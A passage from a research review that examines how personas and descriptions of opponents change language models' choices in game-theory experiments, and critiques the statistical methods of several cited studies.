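All the models except Llama, the smallest, chose far lower numbers against game theorists than against first-year students. GPT-4o's number dropped from 23.7 to 5.9, more than three steps on the ladder. The rules were the same in both cases, so a researcher who saw only one number would have badly misjudged how far the model could reason.

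The four larger models showed no consistent error about students. Compared with the best reply, which is two thirds of the human average, their guesses were too low in seven of the twelve cases and too high in five. They did overestimate the game theorists. GPT-4o's guess of 5.9 implies that it expected an average of about 9, less than half of the real one. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models overestimate their opponents, because most of the models named lower numbers than the human participants. That comparison is misleading, because a player who predicted the human average perfectly would also name a lower number.

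The prompt also assigns the model an identity along with the belief about its opponents, which is a more serious flaw for persona research. After describing the opponents, it places the model in the same group, with "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." A model told that it faces students is therefore also told that it is a student, and it could respond by trying to beat students or by imitating them.

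In some results, the model seems to imitate the people described in the prompt. Two pairs of scenarios used people with high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. With a fraction of 2/3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.7 among high scorers and 41.9 among low scorers. Choosing 41.9 would be a best reply only if the others averaged about 63, which is hard to justify. One of Claude's explanations is written in the voice of a low scorer: "I tend to go with my first instinct". GPT-4o averaged 28.9 among low scorers, which could be a best reply to weak players expected to average 43. The same prompt may thus have affected Claude mainly by changing the role it played and GPT-4o mainly by changing its belief about the other players. An experimenter would need to vary the agent's profile and the opponents' description independently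 to separate these effects.

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* avoids this problem in two of its three prompts. Each prompt gave the usual rules with a fraction of 2/3 and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you", depending on the prompt. In October 2025, 28 models answered each prompt 50 times. These are the median guesses for five of those models.

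| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-one of the models clearly distinguished between human and AI opponents, with a median choice of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. GPT-5 would look like a level-2 player against humans and a perfect equilibrium player against AI models. Its beliefs about them must account for nearly all of the difference, since only the word used for the opponents changed.

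Kyung-Hoon Kim, who ran the experiment, reads the results as a sign of self-awareness, with models ranking themselves above other AIs in rationality and other AIs above humans. The evidence that models rank other AIs above humans is strong. That ranking is also sensible for this game, because a guess of 20 implies that people will average 30, which is close to what students did in the experiments above. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. In 13 of the 21 models, the median guess was the same for "other AI models" and for models "like you". The averages differ slightly, but the models could produce that difference by associating "like you" with more predictable opponents, without any view of themselves.

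The large gap between human and AI opponents suggests that a persona may also change play by changing who an agent assumes it is playing against. A biography of a software engineer or an artist may imply that the other players are people too. This could help explain why Mixtral's agents often chose about 0 without a profile but averaged around 30 with one, whatever their education. The AgentScope experiments did not test this explanation.

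### How well models predict people

The evidence that models overestimate how rational people are is stronger outside the guessing game. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used a large set of human choices between gambles and had models predict which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 problems. A typical problem offers a choice between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the simplest rational rule is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value.

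When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule was 0.28, so the assumption of rationality appeared mostly when the model wrote out its reasoning.

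Part of this may come from the prompt's description of the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which points towards expected value. Gambles also have no opponent, so these results concern how people weigh risks and do not show how many steps ahead a model expects people to think.

Liu and colleagues also varied the description of the person making the choice, using women and men in three age groups from 18 to 85. For all six descriptions, the correlation between the models' predictions and the expected-value rule stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. When they replaced the person with a monkey, it fell to 0.87, and the predictions matched people's real choices better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the six human descriptions. The models could evidently predict less rational choices, but changing the person's age or sex did not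 lead them to do so.

### What people expect of models

People also make assumptions about how rational language models are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game in April 2024, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The winner earned £3, which was split in a tie. Students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Most of this difference came from the share of students who chose 0, which rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models.

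Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would name the same number and share the prize. Expecting cooperation is unusual in a game with one prize and is unrelated to depth of reasoning.

Both expectations were wrong. The researchers had given the task to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and both had answered 50. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50, so a student who chose 0 for a mistaken reason still won the prize. The result is also somewhat uncertain, because every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the one session that began with the human version, the difference between the averages fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically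 significant.

By late 2025, many models did name 0 against other AIs, as some of these students had expected, but they still named about 20 against people. Whether a person is right to expect 0 from a model may therefore depend on whether the model assumes its opponents are AIs or people. In simulations that mix people with persona agents, a human participant's choice can depend on whether the person knows that the "retired teacher" they are playing against is a language model.

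### Two players, where beliefs stop mattering

In the two-player game, a player does not need any belief about the opponent. Suppose the two numbers are *a* and *b*, and *a* is lower. The target is two thirds of their average, or (*a* + *b*)/3. This is below their midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2, and so closer to *a*, which means the lower number always wins. Players cannot choose a number below 0, so 0 wins against every positive number and ties with another 0.

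Naming 0 is weakly dominant, which means it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. For example, naming 10 is as good as naming 0 if the opponent names 50, but it loses if the opponent names 5. The argument holds for any fraction below 1, but only with two players. If three players name 0, 30 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player who named 30 wins.

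Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, used this difference to separate limited reasoning from doubts about others' rationality. In a large group, either can lead to the same choice. With two players, doubts about the opponent don't justify choosing a positive number. Yet only 13 of the 132 students who began with the two-player game chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50.

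The students then played ten rounds with the same partner. In the last round, 73.5% of those who saw their partner's choices chose 0, compared with 26.1% of those who learned only whether they had won. Students who had first played the large-group game even raised their numbers when they moved to the two-player game, where 0 was safe. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people mostly learned to choose 0 by adjusting to what they saw, and that positive numbers in large groups are also mainly due to limited reasoning. But doubts about others matter for some people. In a newspaper contest they cite, almost half of the readers who sent in comments identified 0 as the equilibrium, and 80% of those readers chose a higher number because they expected others to.

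Alekseenko and colleagues also had their five models play the two-player game. Against first-year students, the four larger models averaged between 21.3 and 25.5. Against the audience of economics and psychology conferences, they averaged between 10.3 and 15.4. Llama averaged about 45 against both. The four larger models made two mistakes. They named positive numbers although 0 is dominant, and they adjusted those numbers to the opponent's skill, which is irrelevant in this game. GPT-4o explained one choice of 22 by saying that students without training in game theory would reason intuitively, which is a good argument in a group of 18 but not with two players.

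The agents were told to play with the same skills and education as their opponents. This partly excuses them, since an agent faithfully portraying a first-year student would usually miss the answer. The excuse is weaker for agents portraying a conference audience, because 37% of the real audience chose 0.

The two-player game could serve as a check on persona effects. Suppose an agent in a large group names 30 as an artist and 15 as a professor. If it names 0 in both roles against one opponent, it understands the game in both, and different beliefs about the other players could plausibly explain the gap in the large group. If the artist still names a positive number, the agent is either missing the dominance argument in that role or not trying to win. Trencsenyi and colleagues' student and professor agents were already playing the two-player game, so no belief about the opponent could have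 justified the gap between the roles. The agents may still have relied on such beliefs by mistake, as Alekseenko and colleagues' models did.

### Copies, people and persona players in a coordination task

Beliefs about an opponent can also have little effect when they do not change the best reply. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One version only asked for an answer. A second rewarded players only if they gave the same answer as a partner, and a third only if they gave a different one.

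The researchers measured how often two randomly drawn players of the same kind agreed. For models, the two players were independent runs of the same model.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models did adjust to the incentives. They answered 1 to the number question only 5.8% of the time when any answer would do, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. They were much worse than people at giving different answers from each other. Two copies of a model that read the same prompt tend to reach the same "unusual" answer, and would always do so if the model contained no randomness.

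The standard prompt described the partner as another language model. Ballestero and colleagues then changed this to an identical copy or to "another person". The models' written reasoning reflected the change, but their choices hardly did. Average agreement moved by two percentage points or less in every case, and no change was statistically significant. The exception was a group of models not trained to reason at length, which became better at choosing differently from their partner when they knew it was a copy. The description of the other players mattered much more in the guessing game, where replacing "humans" with "AI models" moved many guesses from about 20 to 0. A likely reason for the difference is that the number 1 is an obvious choice for agreeing with either a person or a model, so a new belief about the partner leaves the best answer unchanged.

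In a final variation, Ballestero and colleagues gave 14 of the models personas built from the gender, age, occupation, race or ethnicity, and education of 50 human participants. They combined these with the "another person" prompt, because describing the partner as "another LLM" would have contradicted the persona. The personas brought the models' agreement rates closer to those of people, although the models remained far worse at giving different answers when that was the goal. Changing the partner's description had almost no effect by itself, so the personas probably caused most of the shift. They could have done so without changing any beliefs, because two copies with different biographies receive different prompts, and this alone makes them less likely to give the same answer. In pairs drawn from all the models, which already differed from one another, personas did not help the models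 give different answers and made them worse at giving the same one.

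## Sex, age, race and other identities in matrix games

The personas in that coordination task combined gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education, so the results do not show which attributes mattered. Jingru Jia and colleagues tried to separate the effects of such attributes in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). They had 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 play each of 13 small games 30 times, and estimated how deeply each model reasoned. They then added demographic personas and used regressions to estimate how much each attribute changed that depth.

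All 13 are matrix games, in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet contains both players' payoffs. Three are competitive. Three are stag hunts, in which cooperating gives the highest payoff, but only if both players cooperate. Three are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In another game one player moves first, and in the remaining three the players lack some information about the payoffs. Most prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, and all asked for a row or column number without any reasoning.

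Each persona had a sex, age, education level, marital status, living area, sexual orientation, disability status, race, religion and political affiliation. After listing these, the prompt told the model to "consider the risk preferences and decision-making processes" of such a person.

Jia and colleagues report that a female persona raised the estimated reasoning depth of several large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and InternLM V2. They also report that homosexual and bisexual personas raised it in GPT-4o and GLM-4 but lowered it in Gemini 2.0 and Granite MoE, a small model from IBM. The weight these findings deserve depends on how the researchers calculated depth.

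### From 30 choices to an estimated depth

The calculation uses a noisy version of the cognitive hierarchy model, in which the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ (tau):

f(k) = τ^k × e^(−τ) / k!

Level-0 players choose at random. A level-k player works out the expected payoff U of each possible move from the relative shares of the levels below k, then chooses move *a* with probability

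exp(γ × k × U(*a*)) / the sum of exp(γ × k × U(*b*)) over all moves *b*.

This is called a logit rule. Its parameter γ (gamma) measures precision. When γ is zero, choices are random, and when it is high, the player nearly always picks the best reply. Because the rule multiplies γ by k, deeper thinkers also make fewer mistakes. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the τ and γ that make the observed choices most probable, and this τ is the reported reasoning depth.

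In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), so the advantage of defecting is 1 + q. This is positive for every q, so defecting is better whatever the other player does.

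Now let τ = 1 and γ = 1. A level-1 player expects q = 0.5, so defecting is worth 1.5 more. The logit rule then gives a probability of defecting of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 81.8%. A level-2 player expects equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 opponents, so it expects a cooperation rate of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 18.2% = 34.1%.

| Level | Share of players | Cooperation expected from the other player | Advantage of defecting | Probability of defecting |
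|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | none calculated | none calculated | 50% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 50% | 1.50 | 81.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 34.1% | 1.34 | 93.6% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 28.6% | 1.29 | 97.9% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 27% or less | 1.27 or less | over 99% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives an overall defection rate of 73.6%, or about 22 defections in 30 games. With τ = 2 and the same precision, the rate is 85.8%, or about 26 in 30, so about four more defections would double the estimated depth.

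### What the fit cannot tell apart

A symmetric game with two moves produces only one useful number, the share of defections, from which to estimate both depth and precision, so many combinations fit equally well. The model predicts a 74% defection rate for a depth of 1 with a precision of 1, a depth of 2 with a precision of about 0.43, and a depth of 0.64 with a very high precision. The reported depth, τ, may therefore depend on where the computer's search began or stopped.

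Results from 30 games also vary a lot by chance. If the true defection rate is 74%, 30 games will usually contain between 17 and 27 defections. Even with the precision fixed at 1, that range corresponds to depths from about 0.2 to 2.6.

Many of the models Jia and colleagues tested have identical depths to three decimals. GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have the same estimate in six of the 13 games. In the two "Bayesian" games, where players do not know which of two payoff tables applies, the value 4.225 occurs 12 times across the 22 models. One possible cause is a ceiling in the estimation. If a model defects in all 30 games, a higher depth estimate (τ) always fits slightly better, so the search stops at an arbitrary value. A player who takes a single step of reasoning and makes no mistakes would also defect 30 times. In the Bayesian games, a model can likewise choose the first row without thinking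 about the other player, because that row has the higher payoff in both tables whatever the other player does.

The appendix suggests a second, worse cause. For 79 of the 208 combinations of 16 main models and 13 games, the estimated precision is 0.000. With zero precision, the formula predicts random choices at every depth, so any τ fits equally well and the reported τ is meaningless. Four of the five main models that scored 4.225 in the second Bayesian game had zero precision there. GLM-4, one of the models in which sexual orientation supposedly changed reasoning depth, had zero precision in 12 of its 13 games without a persona.

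Some entries also contradict each other. GPT-o1 has a depth of only 0.143 in the baseline prisoner's dilemma, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its choosing the move with the best worst case. But that move is defection, since the worst outcome is 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator, and deep reasoning also leads to defection. The reported fit for this game is almost perfect, which requires nearly certain predictions, but a depth of 0.143 would mean that 87% of players choose at random. The rows for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also appear to be swapped between the table of depths and the table of precisions.

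### Kindness and trust that look like shallow reasoning

The fit assumes that a player is motivated only by the payoffs in the matrix. Suppose a model understands the prisoner's dilemma and defects in 26 of 30 games. If a persona makes it kinder and it cooperates in four more games, its estimated depth falls from about 2 to about 1 with the precision fixed at 1, even though its understanding of the game has not changed.

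In the example above, players at every level defect at least half the time, so no combination of τ and γ can describe a player who mostly cooperates. The closest match is random play, so a model that cooperates in all 30 games gets the same score as one that chooses at random.

Such cooperation is common. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, citing experiments with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Newer small models behaved similarly in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), which used the same payoffs in a 15-round game with conversation before each choice. Agents running on four open models, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, played against GPT-4.1 mini, and both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Agents with trusting or dutiful personalities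 cooperated most consistently, while those with analytical personalities were more likely to exploit their partner. Cooperation can increase an agent's own payoff in a repeated game, so these agents were not necessarily being kind. But applying Jia and colleagues' one-shot fit to such choices would make the trusting agents look like shallow thinkers.

In the stag hunts, a change in trust can also be mistaken for a change in depth of reasoning. In the baseline version, cooperating earns 8 if the partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise, while the safe move earns 7 or 5. Cooperating is better only if the partner is more than 83% likely to cooperate. A level-1 player, who expects a 50% chance of cooperation, should play safe, and so should players at every higher level. In the high-payoff version, successful cooperation earns 20 and the required chance drops to 28%, so a level-1 player should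 cooperate. A persona that only made a model more trusting would therefore lower its estimated depth in the first game and raise it in the second.

A reasonable objection is that the prompt told the model to maximise its own number, so kindness should not have affected its choice if the model obeyed. But the persona text also asked the model to consider how such a person makes decisions, including their attitude to risk. The choices alone do not show which instruction had more influence.

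The dictator game can help test whether a persona changes a model's aims or its depth of reasoning. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so there is no opponent to anticipate. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts for this game that differ by one word, describing the player who divides $100 as either "generous" or "selfish". The same design would work with "female" and "male". If that change alters how much a model gives away, the persona affects the model's aims, and a matching change in the prisoner's dilemma can be explained without a difference in reasoning depth.

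### What the regressions contain

The regressions estimate each attribute's effect relative to a reference group. For example, the coefficient for "female" is the difference in estimated depth between female and male personas with the other attributes held constant. It does not show whether the female persona increased the model's depth of reasoning compared with no persona or the male persona reduced it.

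The following table compares the effects described in the main text of *LLM Strategic Reasoning* with the coefficients in its appendix. A coefficient is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Persona | Model | Effect in the main text | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | GPT-4o | higher | +0.274 | 0.126 |
| Female | Claude 3 Opus | higher | +0.146 | 0.047 |
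| Female | InternLM V2 | higher | +0.073 | 0.123 |
| Homosexual | GPT-4o | higher | −0.262 | 0.183 |
| Bisexual | GPT-4o | higher | −0.176 | 0.190 |
| Homosexual | GLM-4 | higher | −0.035 | 0.072 |
| Bisexual | GLM-4 | higher | −0.017 | 0.077 |
| Homosexual | Gemini 2.0 | lower | −0.057 | 0.084 |
| Bisexual | Gemini 2.0 | lower | −0.162 | 0.089 |
| Homosexual | Granite MoE | lower | −0.002 | 0.080 |
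| Bisexual | Granite MoE | lower | −0.122 | 0.084 |

Only the first two effects are significant. The four effects of sexual orientation reported as positive are all negative in the appendix, and the four reported reductions have the right sign but are not statistically significant. For the models from the main text, the only clear result for these groups comes from separate regressions in which the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. In those regressions, a bisexual persona lowered the estimated depth of Granite MoE by 0.936 (standard error 0.344).

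Even the statistically significant effects are small. In the worked prisoner's dilemma, raising the depth from 1 by 0.274, the effect for GPT-4o, would add about one defection in 30 games. Across all 22 models, the coefficient for "female" is positive in 14 and negative in 8. A fair coin flipped 22 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

Education had no consistent effect. Compared with a middle level of education, a graduate degree raised the estimated depth in 11 models and lowered it in 11. For personas with less than secondary education, GPT-4o's estimate was 0.275 higher, about the same increase as for female personas, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.179 lower. In the guessing game, by contrast, average guesses generally fell as the assigned education level rose. One likely reason for the difference is that the guessing-game agents had long biographies,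 wrote out their reasoning and were told to follow the character strictly, whereas Jia and colleagues' prompts mentioned a degree in a list of ten facts and asked for a single number.

Age mattered even less. Of the 44 coefficients for personas under 25 or over 55, only one was significant, for the over-55 persona, which lowered depth by 0.242 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Of the 66 coefficients comparing three racial groups with white personas, 4 were significant, about as many as chance would produce. One was for DeepSeek-V3, and the other three were for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

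Jia and colleagues do not report how many observations each regression used, or whether an observation is one persona in one game or an average over several games, so readers cannot check the standard errors. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, has the same coefficients but a different emphasis, highlighting deeper reasoning by Gemma under heterosexual personas. None of Gemma's coefficients for the other orientations was significant at the 5% level.

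### How many effects chance would produce

The main regressions estimate 484 coefficients, one for each of 22 attributes in each of 22 models. If no attribute had any effect, about 24 would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The appendix marks 30 as significant, but dividing each coefficient by its standard error gives 33, so three marks appear to be missing. At the 1% level, chance would produce about 5 significant results, and the appendix marks 5.

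A few of the 30 effects may be real, but most could be due to chance, and the count does not show which are real. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 484 tests, a coefficient must be about 3.9 times its standard error to pass. The largest ratio is 3.4, for the female persona in Granite MoE, so none passes. If a researcher had decided beforehand to test only sex, there would be 22 tests and the required ratio would be about 3.05. Granite MoE and Claude 3 Opus would pass, but GPT-4o, with a ratio of 2.2, would not. Sex is therefore the attribute most worth testing again.

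The regressions with step-by-step reasoning provide a partial check. They cover 13 of the models and contain 286 coefficients, of which 13 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 14. Jia and colleagues write that prompting for step-by-step reasoning made more attributes significant, but the same 13 models had 19 significant coefficients without it, and none of those 19 was significant with it. For example, the effect of the female persona changed from +0.274 to −0.036 for GPT-4o and from +0.146 to −0.056 for Claude 3 Opus.

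This is not a strict replication, because a different prompt could change how a persona affects a model. But if stable links between identities and reasoning had caused the first set of results, at least some of the same effects should have appeared again. The strongest result with step-by-step reasoning, a rise of 0.616 for GLM-4 with an atheist persona, would pass a correction for 286 tests. However, without the step-by-step instruction, the same persona raised the estimate by only 0.026.

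### Associations in the training text

Jia and colleagues suggest that the shifts come from statistical associations in the training text between words for social groups and patterns of behaviour. Training on human feedback may then strengthen or weaken these associations. The explanation is plausible, but the regressions cannot provide evidence against it because it allows any identity to shift any model's play in either direction.

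A better test would give the same personas to a model before and after its later training. If the associations come from the original training text, the earlier version should already show them. The study comes close to this with Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tested in its standard form and after further training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They report that such training added demographic biases, but neither version of this model has a coefficient that is significant at the 5% level. The 70-billion-parameter model has two after this training, but the researchers did not test its original version.

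*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the meaning of an identity matters by using labels for model families instead of social groups. Between 9 and 25 agents, running on open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, exchanged messages and voted to elect a leader or remove a member. When each agent could see which family the others belonged to, the agents split along family lines, although the task gave them no reason to, and their success rate dropped from 96% to 81%.

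The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that a Gemma agent might appear to everyone as Qwen. The groups followed the false labels, and they also formed when the labels were only colours. The effect therefore did not require the known reputation of a name like "Gemma" or "Qwen", or a similar writing style among agents of the same family. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels showed the split, and none of the 12 without labels did. The researchers counted an experiment as showing the split only if it passed four statistical tests, corrected for multiple testing.

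An equivalent experiment with personas would replace "female" and "male" with "group A" and "group B" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the difference in play disappeared, that would support the idea that the words' associations cause it. If it remained, the cause would be something more general, such as the model's sensitivity to any change in wording.

### Accuracy on reasoning questions, and newer games

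Earlier evidence that identities can harm reasoning comes from questions with correct answers. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), by Shashank Gupta and colleagues, tested four models with 19 personas on 24 datasets and inspired the list of personas that Jia and colleagues used. Some demographic personas lowered accuracy considerably, though the effect varied widely between models, groups and datasets. The bias was sometimes visible because the model declined to answer, but sometimes the model answered normally and was wrong more often, which only a comparison of scores revealed. Simple instructions were not enough to prevent the bias.

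Mistakes on mathematics problems are more direct evidence of worse reasoning than a change in a matrix game, because a kind character has no reason to give a wrong answer. They do not show that a model with the same persona thinks fewer steps ahead about other players. A model could also make more mistakes because it is portraying a stereotype of the group, even though it can still solve the problem without a persona.

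Later work on games has mostly measured sharing and trust instead of depth of reasoning. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the gender of both players with Google's small Gemma 7B model. Average offers stayed between 46% and 48% in every pairing. Offers to women varied slightly more than offers to men, but the model's general approach was the same. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) gave models long backstories with a political identity and tested whether they favoured members of their own party when sharing resources or deciding whom to trust. Group loyalty is part of what the persona is supposed to want here, so favouritism does not indicate how deeply the model reasons.

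Nobody seems to have repeated the 13 matrix games with demographic personas on the leading models of 2026. The older results give some reason to expect smaller effects on estimated depth in these models. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all reason before they answer. The first two had no significant coefficient for any of the 22 attributes, but DeepSeek-R1 had three. In games where one move is always best, a stronger model can find that move under any identity, so if a persona still changes the model's choice, it has probably changed the model's goal.

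## Roles that carry a goal, and when they outweigh payoffs

A role such as industrialist or environmental activist implies what a person wants, unlike an age or a degree. People expect an industrialist to want profit and an activist to want less pollution, and the text that language models learn from is full of the same expectations. Such a persona therefore gives the agent a second goal, in addition to the one set by the game's payoffs. The agent's choice is some evidence of which goal had more influence only when the two favour different moves.

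### Selfish and altruistic characters

The simplest way to give an agent a goal is to state it. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) wrote three short character descriptions for each of four attitudes: altruistic, selfish, competitive and cooperative. The altruists were a philanthropist, a social worker and an environmentalist, and the selfish characters were a "cunning strategist", a businessperson and a politician. The competitive characters included a ruthless trader, and the cooperative ones a community organiser. A control group had a neutral line, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or no line. Each description appeared in 30 random variants of the prompt, which differed in details such as the names of the choices. Three 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 played every variant.

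One game was a six-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player earned $5 per round if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player earned nothing. The second game was the dictator game, in which only the participant decides. The table gives average cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prisoner's dilemma, this is the share of rounds in which the participant cooperated.

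| Persona | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

These effects are large. The gap between altruistic and competitive characters in the prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to about ten choices in 30, compared with about one for the effect of a female persona on GPT-4o in the matrix games. The gap in the dictator game can't reflect depth of reasoning, so the stated attitude must have changed the agent's goal, or at least the goal it portrayed.

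The prisoner's dilemma scores are harder to interpret, because a selfish player can have good reasons to cooperate. Some of the scripted partners played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating, defecting in all six rounds earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22. Cooperating throughout earns $30, and cooperating five times before defecting in the last round earns $32. A perfectly selfish player who knew the partner's rule would therefore cooperate in five rounds out of six. Phelps and Russell had conjectured that selfish characters would sometimes cooperate to win a partner's trust and then exploit it, so a score of 0.41 does not mean the model ignored its role.

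The releases also differed in how much the partner's behavior affected the way they played a role. In the newest release, from November 2023, altruists cooperated at least three quarters of the time whatever the partner did. In the two earlier releases, altruists cooperated noticeably less with partners who defected. Selfish characters also adjusted to the partner in the earlier releases, but not to a statistically significant degree in the newest one.

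The prompt set the goal of earning as much money as possible (in the dictator game, earning money for oneself), but it also required decisions consistent with the role. An altruist could not fully obey both instructions. The altruists' generosity shows that the role had considerable influence, but the prompt explicitly required them to follow it.

Agents whose personas state a goal still respond to payoffs. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, labelled agents "cooperative" or "selfish" and had them play ten-round games in five languages. The four models, tested in February 2025, included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Pairs of selfish agents mostly defected, and selfish agents exploited cooperative ones. The payoffs were penalties, and two versions of the prisoner's dilemma differed only in the penalty for mutual cooperation, which was 2 in the mild version and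 5 in the harsh one. Defecting against a cooperator avoided this penalty altogether, so it was more tempting when the penalty was higher. All four models defected more in the harsh version, although the mix of personas was the same.

A later extension of the same software suggests that the persona can determine whether payoffs affect an agent's choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game in which each of three players could contribute 10 points or keep them. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split the result equally. With a multiplier of 2, a contribution of 10 points becomes 20, so the group gains 10, but the contributor gets back only 6.7 and loses 3.3. Even with 2.9 the contributor loses a third of a point, so a purely selfish player should never contribute.

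Selfish agents hardly ever contributed. GPT-4o did so in none of the rounds, Mistral Large in about 1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in about 2%. Overall contributions still rose with the multiplier in all three models, so the rise must have come almost entirely from the cooperative agents. In this game, only a character that cares about the group has a reason to contribute more when contributions do more good. Huynh and colleagues take Claude's 2% as a sign that its training left a cooperative tendency that partly resists the selfish role, but a difference of one or two percentage points, averaged over eight runs, is weak evidence for that.

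### Four stakeholders in an environmental game

An agent told that it runs a factory has to infer its goal from the role, unlike an agent told to be selfish. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested such roles in *When Personas Override Payoffs*, using a four-player game in which everyone chooses between two actions at the same time.

| Role | Self-interested action | Green action |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Pollute | Invest in clean production |
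| Government | Leave the rules as they are | Regulate |
| Environmental activist | Save resources and wait | Campaign |
| Citizen | Buy cheap goods | Pay more for green goods |

The personas were two or three sentences long. The industrialist runs a large manufacturing group and prefers "profitability and flexibility", but could face harsh regulation after repeated scandals. The activist coordinates public pressure for ambitious climate action. The citizen's text adds that green products cost more now but lead to cleaner communities.

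The researchers used 53 scenarios written by GPT-5-mini, keeping only stories that matched the payoffs. Twelve describe economic emergencies in which self-interested actions pay best. The other 41 favour the outcome in which all four players choose the green action. Some of these 41 are described as mixed, but in the published example of that type, polluting is illegal and clean production is highly profitable.

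Each scenario had four versions, with or without personas and with the payoffs either shown in a table or left for the agent to infer from the story. The same model played all four roles in separate prompts, five times per scenario. The models tested were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers then checked whether the four actions formed a Nash equilibrium.

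One of the economic scenarios is a debt crisis. These are the industrialist's payoffs for every combination of the other players' actions.

| Government | Activist | Citizen | Pollute | Clean | Gain from polluting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Waits | Buys cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 | 15.5 |
| No new rules | Waits | Buys green | 14.0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| No new rules | Campaigns | Buys cheap | 13.5 | −0.5 | 14.0 |
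| No new rules | Campaigns | Buys green | 12.5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Regulates | Waits | Buys cheap | 12.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Regulates | Waits | Buys green | 11.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Regulates | Campaigns | Buys cheap | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Regulates | Campaigns | Buys green | 9.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

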